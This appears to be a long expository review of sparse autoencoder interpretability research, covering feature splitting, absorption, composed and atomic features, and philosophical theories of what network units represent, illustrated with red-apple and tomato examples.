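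An SAE can also leave out a rare feature to represent a common combination. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes a hypothetical layer with two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. An SAE with three latents could use one for each common feature alone and one for both together, leaving none for the rare feature. This gives a lower loss if using a single latent for the pair reduces the loss by more than missing the rare feature increases it. Other researchers soon trained SAEs on a similar case.

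### Toy networks with known features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) made data from two pairs of features, which we can think of as colors (red or green) and shapes (triangle or circle). Each input had one feature from each pair, with strengths between 0 and 1. They trained a tiny network to compress the four feature strengths into two numbers and then recover them. The network represented the two features in each pair as opposite directions, with one pair on each axis. They then trained SAEs on the two-number activations to see whether the latents would match the original features.

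In their first dataset, the two features in an input always had the same strength. Four of the five SAEs in the main comparison found none of the original features, and the fifth found only one. Commenters on the post objected that this wasn't a failure. If red and triangle always have the same strength, every red triangle lies on the diagonal, for example at (0.3, 0.3) or (0.8, 0.8). Red never occurs without an equal amount of some shape, so the combinations describe the data better than the original features do. Anders agreed that the true features of this dataset were not the intended ones.

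The second dataset avoids this problem because the strengths vary independently, but the SAEs learned the combinations even more consistently. The sparsity penalty can explain this. If the strengths are a and b, latents for the original features have a total activation of a + b, while latents for the four combinations have a total of √2 times the larger of a and b. Averaged over all strengths from 0 to 1, the total is 1 for the original features and about 0.94 for the combinations, so the penalty is still slightly lower for the combinations.

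In a third version, 75% of inputs had only one feature. The SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably. The penalty can't fully explain the remaining failures, because with exact reconstruction and the same range of strengths, the average total would be lower for the original features (about 0.63) than for the combinations (about 0.77). The SAEs that learned combinations had probably got stuck on a solution that was worse by their own training objective.

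Till had suggested adding a penalty for latents whose directions aren't at right angles, but when Anders and colleagues tried this, it didn't help. The four combinations are at the same angles to one another as the four original features, only rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty is the same for both sets. A reader replying to Till's post described a quick test on a small language model, in which the penalty lowered a reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 17 or 18 latents active in both cases. The test didn't check whether the penalty brought the latents any closer to the network's components.

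The toy setup is also unusually favourable to combinations. With two features in each set, there are four features and four combinations, so an SAE needs no extra latents to learn the combinations. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the original features when the sets are larger, except perhaps where two features nearly always occur together.

### How a broad latent splits

In one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. This is called *feature splitting*, in which a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

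Splitting can happen even if the network has a single direction for base64. Suppose it also has directions for letters, digits and encoded text, and adds the appropriate one to the base64 direction. An SAE with one latent for base64 does best if that latent points roughly along the shared direction, so that it fires on all base64 text. With three latents, one can point along base64 plus letters, another along base64 plus digits, and the third along base64 plus encoded text. Each input then needs only one of these latents, and a general base64 latent would add nothing. All three latents include the base64 direction, but none of them fires on all base64 text.

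Bricken and colleagues found that their 512-latent SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 latents had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the network's true features might be even more specific, and that small SAEs only summarize them. Till thinks the network may instead have general features for the word "the", for mathematics and for particular topics, and that a larger SAE has room for more combinations of them.

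These interpretations can predict latents that fire on exactly the same text, so finding more specific latents doesn't tell us which is right. Neither does making the SAE larger. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with enough latents, the training objective has an optimal solution in which every data point has its own latent, except that points in the same direction from the SAE's constant vector can share one. As an SAE grows, it could therefore keep splitting its latents long after they had become more specific than the network's most specific features.

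### How a narrow latent absorbs a broad one

Splitting removes the broad latent. A subtler problem arises when the broad latent survives but stops firing in some cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this *feature absorption*.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Let the direction for starting with S be (1, 0) and the direction for whatever else distinguishes "short" be (0, 1). When the text contains "short", both latents fire, with a total activation of 2. If the "short" latent changes direction to (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the whole vector with an activation of 1.41, as long as the S latent doesn't fire. The S latent now fires on "sun" and "silver" but not on "short". Someone who looked only at its strongest examples would label it "starts with S" and miss the exception.

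Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because it is easy to check which letter a token starts with. For each letter, they found the latents that best predicted it. If two latents predicted the letter much better than one, they counted the feature as split, which happened for L but not for N. They then measured how often a letter's latents failed to fire because more specific latents had absorbed the feature. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to solve the problem.

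Dorrell explains both splitting and absorption with one condition, that in an optimal SAE no latent is active only when some other latent is. Suppose an SAE has latents for dogs and for labradors. Whenever the labrador latent fires, the dog latent fires too, so moving part of the dog latent's contribution into the labrador latent can lower the penalty. Dorrell proves that such a pair is never optimal unless the two latents have identical directions. Splitting avoids the pair by replacing the dog latent with latents for separate breeds. Absorption instead narrows the dog latent to "dog other than a labrador", which amounts to splitting with a category for the remaining dogs.

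Red apples are a subset of red things, just as labradors are a subset of dogs. If an SAE satisfies Dorrell's condition, it can't have both a latent for all red things and a latent for red apples, but it can have one latent for red apples and another for all other red things. The second latent would be inactive on every red apple even if the network detects red apples by first detecting red, so a researcher couldn't use it to test whether the network does this.

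Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on text like the SAE's training data, but some did on French, German and computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words fired throughout French text, including every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" fired. The lack of violations on ordinary text therefore depends on the SAE's training data, and doesn't show that the network has no features nested inside others.

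The theory describes an ideal SAE that penalises the sum of its activations, and real SAEs may not reach that ideal. The condition is also necessary for an SAE to be optimal, but not sufficient. Even so, the theory gives a reason to expect splitting and absorption whatever network the SAE is applied to. Jin, Wang and colleagues suggest another possible cause in *C²R*: ordinary training handles each input separately, so an SAE may assign the same underlying feature to different latents on different inputs. They propose changing the training objective to encourage consistency.

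### Splitting latents into smaller pieces

If large SAEs have latents for combinations, those latents should break down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents.

They began by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents like this to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, which means that it had been missing information. Other latents in the larger SAE were close to one in the smaller SAE, and some were close to several, as a latent for blue squares would be to latents for blue and for square.

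The researchers then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the *directions* of an SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and had to reconstruct each of the original directions as a sum of about four of its own. The examples below show how some of the original latents broke down.

| Original latent | Some of its pieces |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with a capital E |
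| Rugby | Sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The pieces matched latents in smaller SAEs fairly closely. To test whether the pieces made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of them and asked it to pick the original latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

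These results show that many latents share directions with simpler ones, but not that the simpler ones make them up completely. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Some of the remaining 45% may be error, but some may be specific to the original latent. For example, "famous", "German" and "scientist" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so a network that can tell the two apart needs something more than these shared pieces. The meta-SAE is also trained to use few latents, just as the original SAE was, so its pieces may themselves be combinations.

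Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of SAE gives a *canonical* set of latents, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Because small SAEs miss some features and large ones merge features, the researchers recommend choosing a size that suits the task. Their experiments covered only two language models and didn't include the largest SAEs.

### The case for atomic features

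*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the hope that Leask and colleagues reject. It starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, each multiplied by a positive strength, and the features can be recovered from the sum.

Given one more assumption, they prove that this list is the only efficient one. No other list can describe every activation vector exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and any shorter list that describes them all exactly must use at least 2K features for some vectors. The original features are therefore "atomic", in the sense that replacing them with combinations makes the description worse.

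The extra assumption, called *richness*, is that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary so much that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains all the resulting vectors. Varying strengths matter because a combined latent has a fixed proportion of its components. If the coordinates are the strengths of red and triangle, a latent that points at (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct a red triangle at (1, 1) but not one at (1, 0.5). No finite number of such latents could cover every proportion, but two latents can if one represents red and the other triangle.

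The three-colour example from Leask and colleagues violates this assumption, because no shape is both red and blue and every red shape is equally red, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. But real data may violate the assumption too. The texts a language model processes are unlikely to include every combination of its features, let alone every combination at every strength.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards atoms by imagining someone who must describe the view from a window in very few words. If a tree stands by a sidewalk every day, "sidewalktree" is an efficient word. But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". That takes as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk" would for the usual view, so having those two words is better. The argument depends on trees sometimes appearing without sidewalks, since otherwise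 no description of the view could separate the two.

They also prove that an SAE too small to hold every atom should still find the most common ones if it allows the right number of active latents. This yields three predictions, which they tested on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron. (An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so that people can search for similar texts.) Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

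| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one | Of 4,096 latents, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger SAEs |
| SAEs trained on different data share latents | 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard method, principal component analysis |
| Large SAEs find both broad features and the narrower ones within them | For spelling, geography and species, average recovery was best at every level in the two largest SAEs |

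The researchers counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared firing patterns instead, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents reappeared in every larger SAE.

The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a broad latent lost through splitting should come back if the SAE keeps growing. Peng and colleagues use pets to explain why. An SAE with one latent available for a family of features learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, so no single latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn separate latents for pet, dog and cat. They call the mixed latents "molecules".

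They saw this pattern with the letter A. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on text beginning with each of four letter pairs.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included some of the general "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the general latent again covered all four pairs, and each pair also had its own latent.

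But the larger SAEs also allowed more latents to be active at once, 128 in the largest compared with 32 in the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the broad latent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, allowing more could make components easier to find. But because the larger SAEs differed in both size and number of active latents, the return of the "a" latent isn't clear evidence about the effect of size.

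The same explanation might account for what Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 SAEs ranged from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, but all had about 43 active on average, so the larger SAEs didn't use more latents at a time. If Peng and colleagues are right, allowing more latents to be active at once should split some of the combined latents into separate latents for their parts.

The persistence of latents is weaker evidence for atoms than it seems. A latent for Einstein could reappear in every larger SAE because Einstein comes up often, and it would count towards the 70% even if it were a combination. The tests also covered only embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing other representations next, such as the vectors passed between a language model's layers.

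### Why the theories disagree

Dorrell's theory implies that an optimal SAE can't contain both a broad latent and a narrower one that fires only when the broad one does. Peng and colleagues prove that a large SAE should contain both. Both theories can be correct because they describe SAEs with different training objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes the sum of the activations, while Peng and colleagues' limits the number of active latents.

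Latents for red and triangle can reconstruct a red triangle at (1, 0.5) with activations of 1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A combined latent and a red latent can do so with activations of 0.71 and 0.5, for a total of 1.21. Both descriptions use two latents, so a limit on the number of active latents doesn't favour either, but a penalty on the sum of their activations favours the one with the combined latent.

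The theories also rest on different assumptions about feature strengths. In the example of the S latent, "short" and "starts with S" both had a strength of 1, so a combined latent could supply the right amount of each. Suppose instead that "short" had a strength of 1.5. A combined latent that supplied enough "short" would then supply too much S, and the S latent couldn't subtract the excess because activations can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that a narrow feature can be stronger than the broad one that contains it, which rules out this kind of absorption.

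It isn't clear which theory better describes SAEs for language models. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the sparsity didn't get rid of absorption, whereas in Peng and colleagues' example, allowing more active latents stopped the broad feature from splitting. But the two studies used different networks and different kinds of SAE. Training both kinds on the same layer, with the same range of sparsity limits, would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the network.

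### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Another option is to change the SAE so that broad and narrow latents can coexist. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges latents in a tree, with broad latents near the root and narrower ones below. A narrow latent can fire only when its parent does. For example, a latent for the name Lily couldn't turn its parent into a latent for female names *except* Lily, because if the parent didn't fire on Lily, the Lily latent couldn't either.

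Cao and colleagues also require the SAE's broad latents to approximate the activation vector on their own, and each further level to improve on the result. Training therefore favors keeping the broad latents useful. During training, the method regularly moves inactive latents to parents that need additional latents.

The usual test, which checks whether one latent fires whenever another does, can link unrelated concepts. In one of the SAEs, a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when a latent for times of day and days of the week was also weakly active, so the test would count politics as a kind of time. Cao and colleagues therefore train a linear probe to find the direction that best predicts when the narrow latent fires, and require both latents to point fairly closely along it.

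They compared several kinds of SAE on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each with about 24,000 latents. Tree SAEs found considerably more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs did. They also showed less splitting and absorption than ordinary top-k SAEs, and merged independent features less often. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the input with small subsets of their latents as well as with all of them, did about as well on these measures but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Tree SAEs had more latents that never fired, and some of their parent and child pairs were still largely unrelated.

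All of these SAEs read the same layer of the same network, so the differences between them come from the SAEs. Neither a tree of latents nor a flat list, then, proves whether the network organises its features in a tree. Trees also suit some categories better than others. A labrador latent fits under "dog", but a red-apple latent belongs under both "red" and "apple". In a Tree SAE, each latent has only one parent.

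### Telling the network from the tool

A red-apple latent that turns up in many different SAEs may still not belong to the network, because SAEs with similar training objectives could all merge the same two features. It is also hard to say when two SAEs have found the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish latents that have similar directions, latents that fire on the same inputs, and latents that have similar effects on the network's output. They prove that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

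As a control experiment, researchers could train SAEs on data with no combinations to find. They could make artificial activation vectors by adding a direction for red to a direction for apple, matching how often the two occur together in real data and how much their strengths vary. If these SAEs produced red-apple latents about as often as SAEs trained on the real network, we would learn little about the network from finding one. In Bolik and colleagues' experiment with artificial sums, SAEs with enough latents mostly kept the features separate, which suggests that merging isn't inevitable. Researchers could also allow more latents to be active. If the red-apple latent were then replaced by separate latents for red and apple, it was probably there only to reduce the number of active latents.

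As with the yellow shovels, the most direct test is to look for sums in the network's own activations, without an SAE. Suppose that two networks represent a green ball as (0, 0, 0), a red ball as (1, 0, 0) and a green apple as (0, 1, 0). The first represents a red apple as (1, 1, 0), which is just the sum of red and apple. The second represents it as (1, 1, 1), with a third neuron that is active only for the combination. An SAE could have a single red-apple latent for either network, and it would fire on the same pictures. But the following calculation gives different results:

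remainder = red apple − green apple − red ball + green ball

The remainder is (0, 0, 0) for the first network and (0, 0, 1) for the second. If the remainder is close to zero in a real network, the network adds nothing for the combination, and the SAE has merged two features. The pictures would need to match closely, because a difference in shade between red apples and red balls could also leave a remainder.

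If there is a clear remainder, researchers can remove it from the activations for red apples and check whether this changes the network's answers more than a random change of the same size does. If it does, the network represents and uses something about red apples beyond red and apple. The test would settle whether the network itself represents the combination, but not how the network computes it.

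## What firing on good instances shows about a category's content

Even if a network represents and uses something beyond red and apple, that something may not stand for red apples. Suppose the 15 photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show typical red apples. One reason to hesitate before labelling the unit "red apple", as most people would, is Fodor's argument that recognising good instances falls short of having a concept. A simpler reason is that the same 15 photographs could be the strongest activators of units with quite different contents.

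### Four contents that fit the same photographs

The unit might stand for red apples or only for typical ones. It might stand for a look that red apples share with other things, such as glossy red roundness. Or it might stand for a disjunction, such as "red apple or tomato". A glossy red apple in a fruit bowl fits all four. If a unit fired exactly when its content applied, three more pictures would be enough to tell them apart:

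| Content | Half-eaten red apple | Red Christmas bauble | Sliced tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Typical red apple | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Glossy red roundness | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Red apple or tomato | Fires | Silent | Fires |

A whole tomato would be less useful than a sliced one. It is glossy, red and round, so the units in the last two rows would both fire.

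Räz gives an example of a shared look from a network that classifies scenes. Researchers reported that the network had learned the concept "airplane" to recognise hangars and airfields, but Räz points out that it may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. He connects this with an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist who hears an unfamiliar word whenever a rabbit runs past can't tell from this whether the word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts", and seeing more rabbits won't help, because every rabbit has those parts. The four contents in the table are easier to separate because they apply to different things.

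But real units don't fire exactly when their content applies. The unit in the earlier example fired on 45 of 50 red apples and 15 of 20 tomatoes. It could be a red-apple detector that also fires on tomatoes by mistake, or an apple-or-tomato detector that misses a few of each. By testing it on more pictures, we could learn more about what makes it fire, but not which firings are mistakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

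### Why content requires the possibility of error

A theory of content has to separate the things a unit stands for from the things that make it fire by mistake. If a unit stood for whatever made it fire, it could never fire wrongly. The label "red apple" would then be shorthand for a list of inputs, and we couldn't use it to explain why a network called a tomato an apple.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, groups the main theories of content by whether they appeal to information (what a state correlates with, and so what causes it) or use (what the state causes).

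The philosopher Fred Dretske based his theory on a strict notion of information. A state carries the information that a red apple is present only if, given that state, a red apple is certain to be present. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, in this sense, a state can't carry false information, so equating content with information would rule out misrepresentation. A quarter of the example unit's firings are on tomatoes, so it doesn't carry the information that a red apple is present. It carries the information that a red apple or a tomato is present, at least in that collection of pictures. On the simplest informational theory, the unit therefore represents "red apple or tomato", and its firings on tomatoes are correct.

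Dretske tried to explain how a state can be wrong by saying that it gets its content during a learning period and can misfire afterwards. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a tomato present during learning would also have triggered a state that supposedly means "red apple". The first objection is weaker for a neural network whose weights stop changing on a known date. The second applies with full force, because if the training pictures happened to include no tomatoes, the unit tracked red apples only by luck.

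Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), is *asymmetric dependence*. Tomatoes trigger the concept RED APPLE only because red apples do. If red apples didn't trigger it, tomatoes wouldn't either, but red apples would still trigger it if tomatoes didn't. Fodor counts a firing as an error when it depends on another kind of firing in this one-sided way.

Fodor's theory works well if people can recognise red apples in many ways, such as by sight, taste or reading a label, and only one of these leads them to confuse apples with tomatoes. It works less well for a unit that detects red apples only by their glossy red roundness. Red apples and tomatoes both trigger that unit because of how they look, and neither connection depends on the other. The theory then seems to imply that the unit represents the look, and that firing on a tomato is correct. We could test for dependence by retraining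 a network to ignore tomatoes and checking whether the unit still fires on apples, but the result might depend on the training method.

According to *teleological* theories, a state stands for what it has the function of standing for, and it has that function because of its history. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both defend such theories but disagree about the standard example of a frog that snaps at any small dark thing that moves. For Millikan, the frog's state means roughly "food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it got them food. For Neander, it means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to. If a frog snaps at a plastic pellet, it has made a perceptual error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

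The same disagreement arises for a network trained to label red apples. Training strengthened the connection from one of its units to the label "red apple" because this made the label correct more often. On a theory like Millikan's, the unit therefore stands for red apples, and firing on a tomato is an error. On a theory like Neander's, the unit may stand for glossy red roundness, so firing on a tomato is correct and the mistake comes later, when the network applies the label because of that look. Applied to networks, both theories assume that training can give a unit a function the way evolution can.

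SAE latents raise a further complication, because training rewarded them for helping to reconstruct activations, not for detecting apples. If a latent has a function, that function may be its role in the SAE, so the teleologist would have to ask what function the corresponding direction has in the original network.

### What later processing does with the signal

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property, and connects them with interpretability researchers' methods. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

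The requirement of use rules out a direction that correlates with red apples but has no effect on later layers. It can also help identify errors. Suppose later layers use the unit to choose between the labels "apple" and "tomato", and the network calls a tomato an apple because the unit fired. The firing caused the network to fail at its task, so it makes sense to call it a misrepresentation. If later layers instead used the unit to decide whether something belongs in a salad, firing on the tomato would have helped.

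Researchers can test how a network uses an activation by changing it, as in an experiment Chalmers describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations for one square from indicating a black tile to indicating a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The real board hadn't changed, so the moves fitted a misrepresentation of it. For the unit that fires on red apples, the corresponding test would be to activate it when the picture shows a green pear and check whether the network answers as if there were a red apple.

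*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task. The unit could represent red apples when the network labels fruit, but apples-or-tomatoes when it makes salad, even if the unit's activity is the same in both cases. This makes it harder to use the unit's content to explain the network's behaviour in general. The same paper drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls that requirement redundant for its own purposes. Chalmers treats it as a test for theories of content, not as something that helps determine the content. He seems right, because we can know that a unit can make errors without knowing which firings are the errors.

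Chalmers reports that few people now expect either information or use to give a complete theory of content. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use is often compatible with several contents. The natural way to combine them for the apple unit is to ask what its firing correlated with in training and what later layers do with it. If both answers are "red apple", there is a good case for calling the unit's firing on the tomato an error, even if the unit works by detecting a glossy red surface.

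It's also less clear what counts as an error in a language model. A latent for red apples that fires on the sentence "There are no red apples left" isn't wrong, even though there are no red apples. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false, and points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The latent may therefore only indicate that the text is about red apples, in which case firing is an error when the text is about something else.

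### Labels that change with the collection

The disjunction problem matters more in practice because a unit's strongest examples don't always look alike, at least in BERT, a language model from 2018. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the activations in its final layer. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

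The researchers then showed two people ten sentences at a time, either strongly activating examples or a random selection, and had them look for a pattern without telling them which kind they were seeing. Both people found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and for only 4 of 29 random selections of sentences (14%). But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), which nothing in the model's training had singled out. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

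Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in its activation space, so the ten furthest along any direction are often similar. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest ten differ between collections. Similarly, the ten northernmost villages in one country may share a dialect, and those in another country a different one, but north doesn't represent either dialect.

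Some directions had a more general meaning. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as neuron 275 became more active. More than a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed such a steady trend in the novels, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

These results come from neurons and random directions in an old model, so they don't show how often labels for SAE latents change. Researchers can also reduce the problem by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict particular next words, using examples for each neuron from at least two parts of a large, mixed text collection. The paper argues that consistent behaviour means more in this case, but that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

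A unit that looks like a red-apple detector in photographs from a greengrocer's might therefore look like a bauble detector in photographs taken at Christmas. If so, "glossy, red and round" would be a better label than "red apple" or "bauble". Räz recommends checking whether different methods agree. One method, feature visualisation, generates a picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. If it produced shiny red discs with no stalks, we would have reason to doubt the label "red apple", even if the photographs that activated the unit most strongly all showed red apples. Räz warns that agreement between methods isn't proof, since they could all miss the same alternative.

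### Whether models share our sense of what is typical

If units stood for typical members of categories, we might expect a model's representations to reflect which members people find typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated an orange, for example, as a more typical fruit than a squash. The study covered more than 40 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but not closed models such as GPT-5, because the test requires access to a model's internal vectors.

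The researchers first grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.45 for the vectors they assign to words before processing any context, and about 0.55 at their best layers. Every model did better than chance. The researchers then compared the models' similarity scores with people's typicality ratings, and for most models the correlation was below 0.2. The models had learned roughly which things are fruit, but their vectors only weakly reflected which fruit people find most typical.

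Bolik and colleagues, who ran the experiment on yellow shovels, repeated this test with SAEs. They measured the overlap between the latents active on a category name and those active on one of its members. The overlap agrees with human typicality ratings if, for example, "bird" shares more latents with "robin" than with "penguin". In their main model, Gemma 3 270M, the correlation between overlap and typicality was close to zero for most categories. The overlap matched the model's own word similarities more closely than people's judgements. It also recovered category boundaries no better than the original vectors.

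Bolik and colleagues counted only whether each latent was active, so their result doesn't show that a latent's *strength* is unrelated to typicality. Suppose "bird" activates latents 1, 2 and 3, "robin" activates 1, 2 and 4, and "penguin" activates 1, 2 and 5. "Bird" and "robin" together activate four different latents and share two of them, so their overlap is 0.5. The overlap between "bird" and "penguin" is also 0.5, even if latent 1 has a strength of 9 on "robin" and only 2 on "penguin".

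Testing with words also differs from testing with pictures, because an unusual apple may be hard to recognise in a photograph, while the word "penguin" is as easy to read as "robin". The results therefore count against the idea that language models organise whole categories around the members people find typical, but they don't show whether a unit in an image network fires most strongly on typical apples.

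### What the strength of an activation measures

The strength of a unit's activation could measure how good an instance something is, how clear the evidence for it is, or how much of the input it takes up. Researchers often treat the strongest activations as the clearest guide to what a unit stands for, which would be reasonable if strength measured how good the instance is. The three usually go together, so they are easy to confuse. The pictures below separate them.

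| Picture | Typicality | Confidence | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny red apple, close up | High | High | High |
| The same apple, far away in fog | High | Low | Low |
| Half-eaten red apple, close up | Low | High | High |
| Shiny red apple, small but in clear view | High | High | Low |

If a unit's activation strength measures confidence, the category should be present more often when the activation is stronger. For example, red apples might make up 70% of the pictures with an activation near 1 and 95% of those with an activation near 3. If strength measures typicality, it needn't follow this pattern, since we can be certain that a half-eaten apple is an apple even though it is atypical.

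Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's 1978 ratings of 449 items, which are part of Shani and colleagues' collection, record how typical an item is of a category separately from how sure people are that it belongs. Researchers could check whether the strength of a language model latent's activation follows typicality or certainty more closely.

Weak activations can be hard to interpret too. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod 2026) quotes an automatic description of a latent for the word "grow" from Bricken and colleagues' SAE. The latent fires most strongly when something literally gets bigger, and more weakly on words like "rise" and "expand". The weaker firings could be errors or correct responses to a meaning close to growth. Chalmers raises a similar problem with Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which other bridges can also activate.

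When researchers amplified that latent, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge and described itself as the bridge. This suggests that activation strength can affect how far a topic dominates the output, which is different from both typicality and confidence. But Grindrod notes that such steering usually needs activations beyond the normal range, so it may not show what ordinary differences in strength do. What strength indicates may also vary between units, and we can't tell from strength alone whether the photographs at the top of a unit's list are its best instances, its most certain ones or just its largest.

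### From rebuilding an activation to parts of its meaning

An SAE rebuilds the vector for a word from a few latents. If we knew what every latent stood for, we might conclude that the word's meaning consists of theirs. Grindrod calls this the *feature composition view*. On this view, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader. In a sentence about a toy lion, the model might remove "ferocious" from the vector for "lion" and add "cuddly".

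Grindrod uses an analogy to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the reconstruction alone. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could combine them in different ways to rebuild many words. But a column is only part of a word's printed shape, not part of its meaning. Similarly, latents could be parts of an activation vector without being parts of what the vector means.

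People can interpret many latents, unlike a strip of paper with half a letter on it, which means nothing. Grindrod agrees that this is some evidence for the feature composition view. But it's weaker evidence than it seems if the interpretation rests on the examples that activate a latent most strongly, because people also found patterns in the strongest examples for random directions in BERT. Evidence that a latent has the right effects on later processing would be harder to dismiss.

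Grindrod then examines which latents in Bricken and colleagues' SAE are active on the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", near the start of *Moby-Dick*. He chooses this word because only four latents contribute noticeably, which should make it an easy case for the feature composition view.

| What the latent responds to | Strength, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "Grow" and its other forms | 45% |
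| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Verbs involving the human body | 8% |

Together these latents describe the word's role in the sentence fairly well. But the "grow" latent supplies almost all of the word's core meaning, while the others add its grammatical form and context. They don't define growing in simpler terms, such as "becoming" and "larger". Because the SAE comes from a one-layer model, Grindrod also looked at a random sample of 25 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The sample included latents for air conditioning, sports injuries and a keyword in computer code, none of which looks like a basic component of other meanings.

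Large SAEs may have more latents than a language has words, so they need not find a small set of basic meanings. Grindrod also points to absorption and to latents for combinations such as red circles, which make it doubtful that sparsity divides meanings in the right places. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to make some latents general, but he found a latent for error handling in a particular kind of computer program even in the most general group of one such SAE. His samples are small and depend on automatic labels, which can be wrong, but they contain little that looks like a list of basic meanings.

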